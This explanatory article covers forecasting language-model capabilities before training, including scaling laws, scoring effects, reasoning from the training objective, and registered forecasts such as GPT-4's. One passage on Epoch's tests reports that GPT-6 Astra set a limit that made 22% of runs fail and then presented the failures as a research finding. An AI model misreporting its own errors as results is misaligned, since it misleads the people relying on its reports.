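# Predicting which capabilities a training objective will produce before the model is trained

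## What it means to predict a capability before training

Predicting a capability before training means stating what an AI model will be able to do before its developer has trained it. The problem exists because developers do not program the abilities of a modern language model one at a time. They choose a quantity for training to improve, collect data, pay for computing time, and then test the finished model to find out what it can do. For a leading model, pretraining alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. A wrong prediction can waste a great deal of money or leave a company with a model that has a dangerous skill it has not prepared for. The experts concluded that researchers still "cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities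 will emerge", although some other properties of a training run are fairly predictable.

### How training works

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Suppose the text contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra". The model receives the first five words and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. If it gives "Canberra" a probability of 20%, the penalty is the negative logarithm of 0.20, which is 1.61. At 45% the penalty would be 0.80. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, so that the penalty shrinks, and then does the same for the next stretch of text, over trillions of tokens. The average penalty is the loss:

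loss = −(1/N) × [ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2) + … + ln p(token N)]

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The objective of pretraining is to lower this loss. The formula has no term for geography, programming or honesty, so a model learns these only to the extent that they help it predict the next token.

Post-training follows pretraining. In fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on examples they have selected, such as good answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, they reward some outputs and penalise others. The reward may come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and coding, from an automatic check that the answer is correct. Because the objective changes between the two stages, a forecast about pretraining may not hold for the product people use.

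Researchers measure the size of a training run by its compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. They commonly estimate it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this estimate, Meta's Llama 2 7B, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, took 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. The largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, more than a thousand times as much.

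Researchers measure what a model can do by running it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The most common score is accuracy, the percentage of questions answered correctly.

### From the objective to useful work

Four steps link a training objective to a capability, and a forecast can fail at each one. Training on the objective lowers the loss. A lower loss usually means that the model gives right answers a higher probability. Higher probabilities produce better benchmark scores, and better scores should mean that the model can do more useful work.

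Loss is the easiest part to predict. Scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate loss or a task score to compute, model size or amount of data, have held across six orders of magnitude of model size. They are empirical regularities, with no guarantee that they hold beyond the observed range. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, point out that researchers have a poor understanding of why the laws hold. That makes it hard to tell which of them would still hold if developers changed how they train models.

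Predicting a particular answer from loss is less reliable, because loss is an average over all kinds of text. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) states two assumptions of the usual method, that average loss contains enough information to predict every task score and that an S-shaped curve describes the relation. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) shows how the average can mislead. It tracked Pythia 160M, a small open model, on a task that requires the right name at the end of a sentence such as "Anna and Tom sat down, and Tom passed the salt to". Between training steps 1,000 and 10,000, the model's loss on a sample of ordinary text fell steadily from 3.73 to 2.68, while its accuracy on the names dropped below chance and then recovered.

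However, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of several sizes, trained with different methods for getting more out of limited data, and found that their task accuracy followed a single curve when plotted against loss on held-out text. That accuracy is a mean over five benchmarks, though, so it can change smoothly even while one skill temporarily gets worse.

The next step, predicting the score from the probability, fails because of how the test is scored. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the calculation for multiple-choice tests. The scorer takes the model's probability for each listed option, ignores every other token, rescales the options' probabilities to add up to 100%, and marks the question right only if the correct option has the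 largest share. The table applies this to the Australian example, with invented probabilities for Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth.

| Stage of training | Probability of "Canberra" | Probability of "Sydney" | Melbourne and Perth together | Loss on this token | Canberra's share of the four | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 30% | 10% | 1.61 | 33% | Wrong |
| Middle | 26% | 50% | 6% | 1.35 | 32% | Wrong |
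| Late | 45% | 40% | 5% | 0.80 | 50% | Right |

The loss improves at both steps. Canberra's share slips slightly in the middle because the model learns even faster that Sydney is a plausible answer, and the mark changes all at once. Predicting the mark therefore requires predicting Sydney's probability as well as Canberra's, and the loss on the correct token contains no information about Sydney's.

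Post-training and prompting also affect scores. Models became sharply better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, a gain that a forecast based on compute alone would have missed. Because post-training and data choices blur the relation between pretraining compute and final performance, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the highest score attainable after post-training for a given amount of pretraining compute. This upper boundary proved much more predictable than the scores of the pretrained models. A developer can use it to estimate what is possible with good post-training, though a particular model may score lower.

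The last link is between benchmark scores and useful work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested six leading models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly. The best two, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on the checklist Epoch would apply to an employee. Every output would still have gone back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models under study. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with newer models, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of benchmark results, and again none reached the employee standard. A model's work also has to reach a certain quality before it is useful. Epoch removed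 a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and the group now partly automates that step. Scores can therefore climb steadily for a long time without changing how much work a company hands over to models, and then that amount can change quickly.

### Four questions of rising difficulty

"What will the model be able to do?" covers several questions, and success on an easy one is poor evidence about a hard one.

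One kind of prediction is how high scores will go on an existing benchmark. Smaller models already score above chance on it, so the forecaster can extrapolate from their results. Even here, the direction of the trend can mislead. Anwar and colleagues describe a contest that collected tasks on which larger models did worse, but on almost all of them performance improved again at the largest scale measured.

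It is hard to predict when models will gain an ability that current ones lack. If ten models all score zero on a task, their scores don't indicate whether the eleventh will too. An ability is called emergent when performance stays near chance in smaller models and then rises sharply in larger ones. Forecasters can sometimes detect progress earlier by measuring the probability a model gives the right answer instead of its accuracy, since a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% is visible long before the model answers correctly. But they have to find such a measure beforehand, and Anwar and colleagues see too little evidence that a suitable one exists for every ability described as emergent.

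*What side effects will training have?* Training towards one behaviour changes others. Researchers found in 2022 that larger models were more likely to mimic the political views of the person they were talking to, which no developer had intended. To predict side effects, a forecaster has to reason about behaviours that the objective doesn't directly target, often without earlier measurements of them.

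If nobody has listed an ability, the forecaster has no benchmark, curve or question for it. The usual statistics don't count the omission as an error, because they cover only the abilities in the forecast. A method could have an excellent record on 50 benchmarks and still give no warning of the ability that turned out to matter. Anwar and colleagues regard the present situation as risky because scaling laws make it easy to build a better model, while the specific abilities that come with it stay hard to anticipate.

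### Targeted and untargeted capabilities

A capability is targeted if the developer designed the training objective or data to produce it, and untargeted otherwise. For example, rewarding a model for writing programs that pass their tests targets programming. The untargeted capability that has drawn the most attention is the hacking skill of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

In pretraining, the distinction between targeted and untargeted capabilities is hard to draw. The objective is only to predict tokens, so almost everything a pretrained model can do is untargeted. Some writers use "emergent" in this loose sense, and *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) records its use for any ability that develops implicitly while a model learns to predict tokens. But the training text is full of worked sums, translated sentences and debugged programs. A model that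 learns to add from a million examples of addition has learned the skill directly from the data, even though nobody set it as a goal.

Developers sometimes include examples of a skill in the training data on purpose. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI put part of the training set of GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level mathematics problems, into the pretraining data. GPT-4 then scored 92% on that benchmark. OpenAI had targeted the skill to some degree, though the training objective was still only to predict the next token. Examples can also get in by accident. OpenAI found that portions of another benchmark, BIG-bench, had entered the training data, and left that benchmark out of the reported results. When the leaked material includes the test questions themselves, a high score may reflect memory more than skill. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*,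 most developers neither track nor disclose such contamination. Outsiders who see a surprising ability therefore often cannot tell whether the training data contained examples of it.

### Registered predictions and held-out tests

A registered prediction is recorded before its outcome can be known. For example, OpenAI registered predictions of GPT-4's coding scores before training had finished. In a held-out test, researchers fit a formula to some existing models and check how well it predicts the results of the others. Held-out tests are far cheaper, and they provide most of the published evidence about prediction methods.

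Retrospective tests also make a prediction method look better than it is, because the researcher can try several curve shapes, several ways of dividing weak models from strong ones, and several sets of tasks while the results are already available. Five curve shapes and four dividing lines make 20 versions of a method, and the best of the 20 will seem to predict well even if it came out on top only by luck. This can happen without any dishonesty, since a reasonable researcher who sees a bad fit will try to improve it.

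*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) contains both kinds of test and is open about the choices involved. The researchers fitted formulas to 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones that already existed. For two arithmetic tasks, the standard compute cutoff left so many near-perfect models in the fitting set that the prediction became trivial, so they lowered the cutoff to a quarter of its usual value and removed GSM8K from the inputs. Both changes made the test harder, but the researchers made them after seeing the data. To guard against fooling themselves, they also published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 models that had been released or added to their collection since. The formulas predicted the performance of these models well.

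Registering predictions in advance deserves more weight than the held-out check. But the formulas use a new model's scores on common benchmarks to predict its score on a harder task, so the model must be trained before anyone can use them. A registered formula of this kind shows that abilities move together in a stable way, but not whether anyone could have predicted the score before training. Registration also doesn't prevent forecasters from choosing easy questions.

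### Measuring how wrong a forecast was

For scores, the simplest measure is absolute error. A forecast of 70% for a model that reaches 76% is off by 6 percentage points. The mean absolute error averages these gaps regardless of direction, so one forecast 10 points too high and another 10 points too low give a mean of 10, not 0. The error is hard to interpret without a baseline. If the previous model scored 88% and the new one scores 90%, a forecast of no change is off by only 2 points.

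When accuracy is close to 100%, a small error in percentage points can hide a large error in the predicted failure rate. Suppose the forecast is 91% and the model scores 99%. The error is 8 points, but the forecast implied 9 failures in every 100 attempts and the model makes 1, so the predicted failure rate was nine times the actual rate. With a forecast of 41% and a score of 49%, the same 8-point error changes the failures only from 59 to 51. The difference between 91% and 99% grows when a task has many steps. If a task needs 20 steps in a row and each succeeds independently, a model that gets each step right 91% of the time finishes about 15% of such tasks, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 82%.

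The Brier score is suited to forecasts about whether something will happen. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. Someone who gives an 80% chance that a model will pass a test scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it passes and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. A person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 without knowing anything, while someone whose 80% forecasts come true four times in five averages 0.16 on them.

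"Brier score" also refers to a measure of model performance. Schaeffer and colleagues compute it for each multiple-choice question by adding up the squared gaps over all the options, so it ranges from 0 to 2. In the early row of the table above, with Melbourne and Perth equally likely, the score is about 0.71. This measures the model's answer about Australia and can't be compared with a human forecaster's 0.16.

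## Reasoning from the training objective to the abilities it rewards

Once a developer has chosen the training objective, a forecaster can ask what it rewards and deduce what a model will do well and badly as a result, before anyone has trained even a small model. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) call this the teleological approach in *Embers of Autoregression*, from the Greek *telos*, meaning "goal".

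Biologists reason the same way. Clark's nutcracker buries thousands of seeds a year and has to find them months later, so one would expect it to remember places well. In memory tests it does better than the scrub jay, a relative that relies much less on buried food. The approach also explains faults. Human spines evolved for life on four legs, and biologists blame some back pain on walking upright.

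Three facts define the problem for a language model: the task is next-token prediction, the data is internet text, and the learner is a neural network. McCoy and colleagues left post-training out of their analysis, reasoning that pretraining is much longer.

### Three predictions from next-token prediction

Their running example is the shift cipher, a code that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, which people use on internet forums to hide spoilers, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Decoding takes no judgement, so a program of a few lines can decode any message, and changing one number adapts it to any other shift.

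A language model, by contrast, looks for the most probable continuation of the text so far. Bayes' rule splits that probability into two factors:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor is the probability of this coded message if the proposed decoding is right. The second is the probability of the decoding as a piece of text, regardless of the code. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every answer but one, so the second can't affect the result. A trained model's estimates are never that exact, so the first factor doesn't fully rule out the other answers, and the second can affect which one the model gives.

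GPT-4 decoded a sentence ending "their names were chanted for security reasons" with "changed" in place of "chanted". Suppose a model has learned the cipher well enough to rate the coded text 20 times more probable under "chanted" than under "changed". If "changed" makes the sentence 100 times more probable as English, the wrong answer is still 5 times more probable overall.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this method as computational-level analysis, which concerns the problem a system solves and leaves open how it does so. The method therefore doesn't assume that the model carries out this calculation.

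Three predictions follow. Models should be more accurate when the right answer is likely text. They should do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty, because rare tasks provide fewer examples to learn from. Unlikely inputs should reduce accuracy less than unlikely outputs, because networks often handle unfamiliar inputs well, while there is nearly always some doubt about the output. These predictions concern relative accuracy and don't imply that a model can't do the harder task.

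### What GPT-4 got wrong

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 tasks, most of which a short program could do perfectly. To vary how likely the answer was, they took 100 sentences from a news site, swapped some words for improbable ones, and then shuffled the words of the resulting sentences. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

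| Task | Case predicted to be easier | Accuracy | Case predicted to be harder | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | Ordinary sentence | 51% | Shuffled words | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Ordinary sentence | 97% | Shuffled words | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | Ordinary sentence | 83% | Shuffled words | 2% |
| Decode an ordinary sentence | Shift of 3 | 76% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
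| Form an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Apply a formula | (9/5)x + 32, Celsius to Fahrenheit | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

The failure with a shift of 2 is hard to explain by difficulty. GPT-4 also scored 82% with a shift of 1, and a person who can shift letters by one and by three can shift them by two. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common in internet text, and GPT-4 scored under 3% on all the others.

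In a large sample of web text, alphabetical order appeared about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. The frequencies of ascending and descending order, which are typically used for numbers, differed only by a factor of 1.5. GPT-4 sorted numbers with similar accuracy in both directions, scoring 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order.

The approach also let the researchers predict particular wrong answers. When they replaced one word of an ordinary sentence with an odd one, GPT-4 produced the ordinary word more often than the right one. With a shift of 10, where it had learned almost nothing about the code, it sometimes answered with famous quotations, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". The formula implies this kind of error when its first factor carries no information.

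McCoy and colleagues did not register these predictions in advance. They published their hypotheses together with the results, tested models that were already available, and deliberately chose tasks on which they expected errors. One detail of the predictions was also wrong. A cipher shift of 13 is by far the most common online, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3, perhaps because its training text had a different mix of documents.

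A later version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), extended the tests to five models and found the effect of output probability in all but two combinations of model and task. The paper acknowledges that other objectives would probably produce the same pattern, since any system that learns from frequencies does worse on what is rare. The results are therefore better evidence about learning from internet text than about next-token prediction in particular.

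### Models that were also trained to reason

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was a harder test. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it on reasoning problems, and it works through a long hidden chain of steps before it answers. The 2023 predictions concerned next-token prediction, but o1's training objectives gave reason to expect two different effects. Rewarding good reasoning should help with mechanical tasks, while the pretraining that o1 presumably also went through should leave the old pattern in place. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found both the improvement and the old pattern.

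On the cipher, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, compared with 13% and 51% for GPT-4. o1 was far more accurate on both, but the gap between likely and unlikely answers was no smaller, at 45 points compared with GPT-4's 38.

The gap between common and rare tasks, however, nearly vanished. On second-letter acronyms, where GPT-4 had scored 3%, o1 scored 99.9%. The researchers suspected that the tests had become too easy, so they made some harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 again sorted better in alphabetical order than in reverse. OpenAI discloses how many tokens o1 uses for its hidden reasoning, and o1 used far more on the rare cipher and the rare acronyms than on the common ones, even where its accuracy was the same.

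Someone reasoning from the two objectives could have predicted these directions, but not whether o1 would decode 60% or 92% of ordinary sentences.

The cipher is even less revealing with newer models. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026), a study of prompting, tested models on decoding seven-letter words with all 25 shifts. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, got 98.4% right at its highest effort setting. It made only 10 errors in 625 attempts, so the rare shifts as a group can't have trailed the common ones by more than 2 points. Single words are easier to decode than whole sentences, however, and these words were all common strings, so the test can't show whether unlikely answers still cause errors. But the failure on rare shifts, which had looked striking in GPT-4, was gone from at least one model within two years.

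### What perfect prediction would require

McCoy and colleagues used the objective to look for weaknesses, but others have used it to argue that a model could gain almost any ability. In the post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023), a prominent writer on AI risk, argues that predicting text can be harder than writing it. He therefore rejects the common view that a language model can't become more capable than the people whose writing it imitates. For example, somewhere on the internet there is probably a list of large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Whoever wrote the list picked two primes and multiplied them, which is easy. To predict the factors from the product, a model would have to factorise it, which is far harder. Similarly, writing the results section of a scientific paper takes no foresight once the experiment is over, but predicting it means knowing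 how the experiment will turn out. A person can also make a mistake without having the insight needed to predict it.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes that produced it.

As an answer to the imitation view, this succeeds. Loss can go on falling after a model predicts text better than any person does, so the objective contains no ceiling at the human level. In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky explains that the post was meant as a reply to that view. Another commenter objects that what a loss function favours "tells you very little about what the system will do". The prime factors illustrate the objection well. The objective rewards factorising enormous numbers just as it rewards correct spelling, yet Yudkowsky takes it as obvious that GPT models won't manage it for large primes.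 Others point to limits on model size, architecture and training data. (A separate objection, that small errors compound as a model writes, concerns the text it generates.)

If the objective rewards nearly every ability, a forecaster needs to know which ones the model will learn first and how much training they take. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern (2020) tried to infer an order from how much each kind of knowledge improves prediction. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how often letters and spaces occur reduces this to about 5, and learning which words exist reduces it to 3 or 4. Learning associations between words, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington", brings the loss below 3, and at about 2 the model's sentences begin to make sense. Humans have a loss of about 0.7.

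By that stage the remaining gains are tiny. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that has learned nothing about names and pronouns has to guess between "he" and "she". That adds one bit to its loss, or 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. Gwern estimates that forgetting whether someone in a story is alive or dead adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. The last small reductions in loss would then require most of what people call understanding.

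Gwern had never found this argument convincing on its own. The signal from rare reasoning problems might be so faint that a model would need more text than exists, or a model might go on absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind about whether the approach worked, but not about whether anyone could forecast the results. The essay extends the scaling law for GPT-3,

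loss per token = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is compute in petaflop/s-days (one is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP). With a thousand times GPT-3's compute, the loss falls from 1.73 to 1.24. To the question of what abilities the lower loss would bring, Gwern answers "I don't know".

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes the idea of a learning order more precise. It treats a network's knowledge as separate chunks, called quanta, and proposes that training adds them in order of how often they are useful. Each new chunk helps with fewer tokens than the one before, so the total loss falls smoothly even though individual skills can appear suddenly. This order agrees with the finding that models do better on common tasks than on rare ones.

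Forecasting with this rule, though, would require listing the chunks, including those that no existing model has learned, and counting how often each one helps. The training text isn't labelled with this information. In the talk *Intuitions on Language Models*, the OpenAI researcher Wei (2024) describes next-word prediction as "extreme multi-task learning" and analyses the phrase "Biden married Neilia Hunter, a student". Predicting "Hunter" requires biographical knowledge, predicting the comma and "a" requires grammar, and "student" may be impossible to predict.

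### Many solutions to one objective

Even knowing everything the objective rewards wouldn't be enough to determine what a model can do, because many different sets of abilities produce the same average loss. One model might always predict pronouns correctly, while another guesses them but reaches the same loss by predicting surnames better. The forecasting model in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* uses the probabilities of individual tokens, which contain information that is lost in averaging.

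Real models differ in this way on the ciphers. Claude 3 decoded some rare shifts well, while GPT-4 had failed on nearly all of them. McCoy and colleagues infer that Claude 3 had learned a more general method. In the test by Chen and colleagues, the small GPT-4o mini scored 77%, against 44% for Meta's far larger Llama 3.1 405B and 30% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. All these models share a pretraining objective, so it can't explain the spread, though differences in post-training may explain part of it.

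Data, architecture and optimisation determine which of the possible solutions a model learns. The effect of data is easiest to see in arithmetic. According to Gwern, a network can probably store tens of thousands of sums as a list in the space that a general method of addition would take. If the training data has few examples, the list is easier to learn and predicts just as well. Once there are enough different sums, the list becomes too long and the general method is a more efficient way to lower the loss.

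The length of training matters too. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) describes "grokking", a discovery that OpenAI researchers published in 2022. Small networks first memorised their training examples and failed on new ones. After much more training on the same examples, their accuracy on new ones rose sharply from chance towards 100%. A developer couldn't have used a good score on the training examples to tell which stage a network had reached, because the networks fit those examples at both stages.

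Architecture further limits which of the rewarded abilities a model can learn. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, even if the writer spent an hour choosing the word. Letting the model write out intermediate steps, as o1 does, gets around this limit without changing the pretraining objective.

Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares language models to brains, using predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input. If the theory is right, mice and people have roughly the same objective, so knowing that objective would help very little in predicting which of them can do algebra.

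### Whether anyone could derive an ability without training

Havlík argues that it is probably impossible to work out a large network's abilities in advance. Knowing what each artificial neuron does is not enough to deduce what billions of them do together. Knowing the data is not enough either, because a model may miss patterns in it or pick up patterns that people haven't noticed. Havlík borrows the phrase "underivability except by simulation" from the philosopher Mark Bedau, who applied it to cellular automata, grids of cells that change state by simple rules. To find out what such a grid looks like after a thousand steps, one has to run the thousand steps, and the equivalent for a neural network is to train it.

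Havlík also cites an experiment in which changing a single weight by about 0.0000000001 at the start of training could have the same effect as starting again with a new set of random weights.

This is a strong argument against deducing exactly what one network will do, but a much weaker one against forecasting. Weather is also extremely sensitive to small changes, yet forecasters can predict that January in Toronto will be colder than July, even though they can't compute the temperature on a given day next January. Loss is predictable in a similar way, since scaling laws hold across runs that start from different random weights. A small training run is a partial simulation that takes far less compute than the full one. OpenAI's registered predictions of GPT-4's coding scores relied on such runs, so they required no derivation from first principles.

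The teleological approach is another kind of counterexample, because it led, without any simulation, to correct claims about which tasks are hard for models. Those claims were comparisons, which can hold despite differences between runs that would make a forecast of an exact score wrong. Havlík's argument still largely applies to abilities unlike any that earlier models have shown, because there are no previous scores to extrapolate and the objective gives at most a reason to think the ability would lower the loss.

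For a developer, reasoning from the objective is therefore most useful for deciding what to test. It takes little effort and can reveal weaknesses that nobody had thought to list. For example, an ordinary test of code-breaking would not vary how likely the hidden sentence is, because that makes no difference to a person who knows the method. The approach is less useful for finding unlisted strengths, since next-token prediction rewards almost every ability to some degree. It also can't be used to predict how good a model will be at something or when. In 2023 a forecaster could have identified rare ciphers as a weakness, but could not have deduced from the objective that a model would decode them almost perfectly by early 2025. The analysis also has to be redone whenever developers add a new objective, as they did with o1.

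## Extrapolating benchmark scores from small training runs

To estimate how a planned model will score on a benchmark, developers train much smaller models in the same way and extend the trend in their results. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the architecture, data and training settings of the planned model, and design a series of smaller versions.
2. Train the smaller versions with different amounts of compute.
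3. Measure each one's loss, its score on the benchmark, or both.
4. Fit a curve to the measurements.
5. Extend the curve to the compute of the planned run, and record the value there as the forecast.

The small models have to resemble the planned one, especially in their training data. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained one series of models on a mixture of web pages, code and mathematics, and another on web text alone. Both series improved steadily on general questions, but the web-only series stayed at chance on code and mathematics. A curve fitted to one series would be useless for forecasting the other's coding score.

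### The loss law

For loss, a common formula is

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is compute and a, b and c are numbers chosen to fit the small models. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since no model could predict every next word with certainty.

Suppose c is 1.7, b is −0.05, and the first term equals 1.0 at 10²⁰ FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the first term by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. The loss is 2.70 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 2.59 at 10²¹ and 2.41 at 10²³. Because the first term changes by the same factor with every tenfold increase, it follows a power law. It forms a straight line on logarithmic axes, which is easy to extend.

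Compute alone doesn't quite determine the loss, because a developer can spend the same amount on a large model with little text or a small model with a lot. A more detailed version of the law therefore treats the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D, separately:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here E has the same role as c.

### From compute to accuracy

The direct method skips the loss and fits a curve to the benchmark scores themselves. Krajewski and colleagues use the law

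−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy as a fraction, log is the natural logarithm, and A and α are fitted separately for each benchmark. On a multiple-choice test they first rescale the scores so that guessing counts as zero. With four options, for example, a raw score of 40% is a fifth of the way from chance to perfect, and becomes 20%.

Suppose one small model scores 40% at 10²⁰ FLOP and another scores 55% at 10²¹, on a test where guessing earns nothing. The values of −log Q are 0.916 and 0.598, so ten times the compute has multiplied −log Q by 0.652. Multiplying by 0.652 again gives 0.390 at 10²² FLOP, or an accuracy of 68%, and doing so once more gives 0.254 at 10²³ FLOP, or 78%. The table shows the predictions if the second model scores 57% instead.

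| Compute (FLOP) | Accuracy if the second model scores 55% | Accuracy if it scores 57% |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ (measured) | 40% | 40% |
| 10²¹ (measured) | 55% | 57% |
| 10²² (forecast) | 68% | 71% |
| 10²³ (forecast) | 78% | 81% |

A 2-point difference in one measurement has grown to more than 3 points in the forecast. Differences of 2 points are common, because a score of 55% on a 500-question test typically varies by about that much depending on which questions the test happens to include. Fitting the curve to dozens of models averages out some of this noise, but it doesn't help if the true trend has a different shape from the curve.

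The two-stage method forecasts the loss first, or the probability of the correct answer, and then converts it to accuracy. The conversion is usually an S-shaped curve, since accuracy stays near chance while the loss is high, climbs as the loss falls, and levels off near the top. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, published their fitted formulas. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, they are:

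task loss = 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24 + 0.45

accuracy = 1 − 0.74/(1 + e^(−4.83 × (task loss − 0.62)))

Task loss is the loss on the correct answer alone, adjusted for its length. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 3.95 trillion training tokens, the first formula gives a task loss of 0.21 + 0.09 + 0.45 = 0.75, which the second converts to an accuracy of 51.5%. The actual model scored about 49%, and the forecast from the unrounded coefficients was within 0.6 points of that score. Rounding the coefficients to two decimals therefore moves the forecast by more than a point.

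The second stage assumes that two models with the same loss will get the same score. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* supports this for models of different sizes. However, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, found counterexamples while developing models at ByteDance. At the same loss, their smaller models sometimes scored higher than larger ones on a Chinese exam benchmark. Changing how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) varied during training also changed the GSM8K score at a given loss.

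An S-shaped curve may also be the wrong shape. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, such curves had a mean absolute error of 3.56 points over 66 tasks, while a neural network trained to make the forecasts had an error of 1.99. But the network also uses scores from earlier in the model's training run, so it can't make forecasts before the run has started.

### What OpenAI registered about GPT-4

The best-known forecasts of this kind are from 2023. OpenAI fitted the loss law to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, measuring loss on internal code that was not in the training data. It predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the training run started, without using any partial results, and the prediction was very close.

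The company also forecast results on HumanEval, a benchmark in which a model writes short Python functions and automatic tests check them. The pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed. For this it used a power law,

−(average of log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

fitted to models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. It registered the predictions before training ended, using only information available before training began.

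OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by how well the smaller models did on them. It published a graph for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It says the predictions for the other five were almost as good, and that the main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. The report gives no error in percentage points for any group.

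This was a demanding test, because the forecast covered a thousandfold increase in compute and was recorded before anyone knew the result. But the forecast didn't cover all of GPT-4's coding ability. The method only works on problems that every small model solves at least once in many attempts, because otherwise there is no pass rate to put into the formula. It therefore can't predict performance on problems that only the large model can solve, which are the ones that would reveal a new ability.

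The forecast quantity, an average of log pass rates, also differs from the usual score, which is the average pass rate. Suppose a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Its average pass rate is 50%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 30%, because the logarithm gives more weight to the hard problem. The registered predictions were therefore not forecasts of GPT-4's published HumanEval score of 67%.

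### Registered forecasts since GPT-4

OpenAI wrote that it planned to register predictions "across various capabilities" before future large training runs, and hoped other developers would do the same. It is unclear whether the company has done so. Marin, an open project that publishes its models and training records, has registered at least two forecasts, both of loss.

Delphi is a series of language models trained with a single set of methods. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the team forecast the final loss of the largest model to within 0.2%. That model has 25 billion parameters and took 10²³ FLOP to train, about 300 times the compute used for the forecast. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several ways of forecasting the seven largest Delphi runs. The team's prior forecast missed the loss by 0.018 on average, while a standard loss law fitted to the 81 smaller runs missed by 0.149,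 which shows that good small runs can still produce a poor forecast if they are fitted badly.

The other forecast concerned a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reported that the team had registered a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active at a time. The final loss was lower, so the model did better than predicted, but the difference is still a forecasting error.

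Marin's team also uses a two-stage method to forecast MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K scores. These forecasts can be inaccurate even when the loss forecast is within 0.2%, because the second stage adds its own error.

### An outsider's forecast of GPT-4

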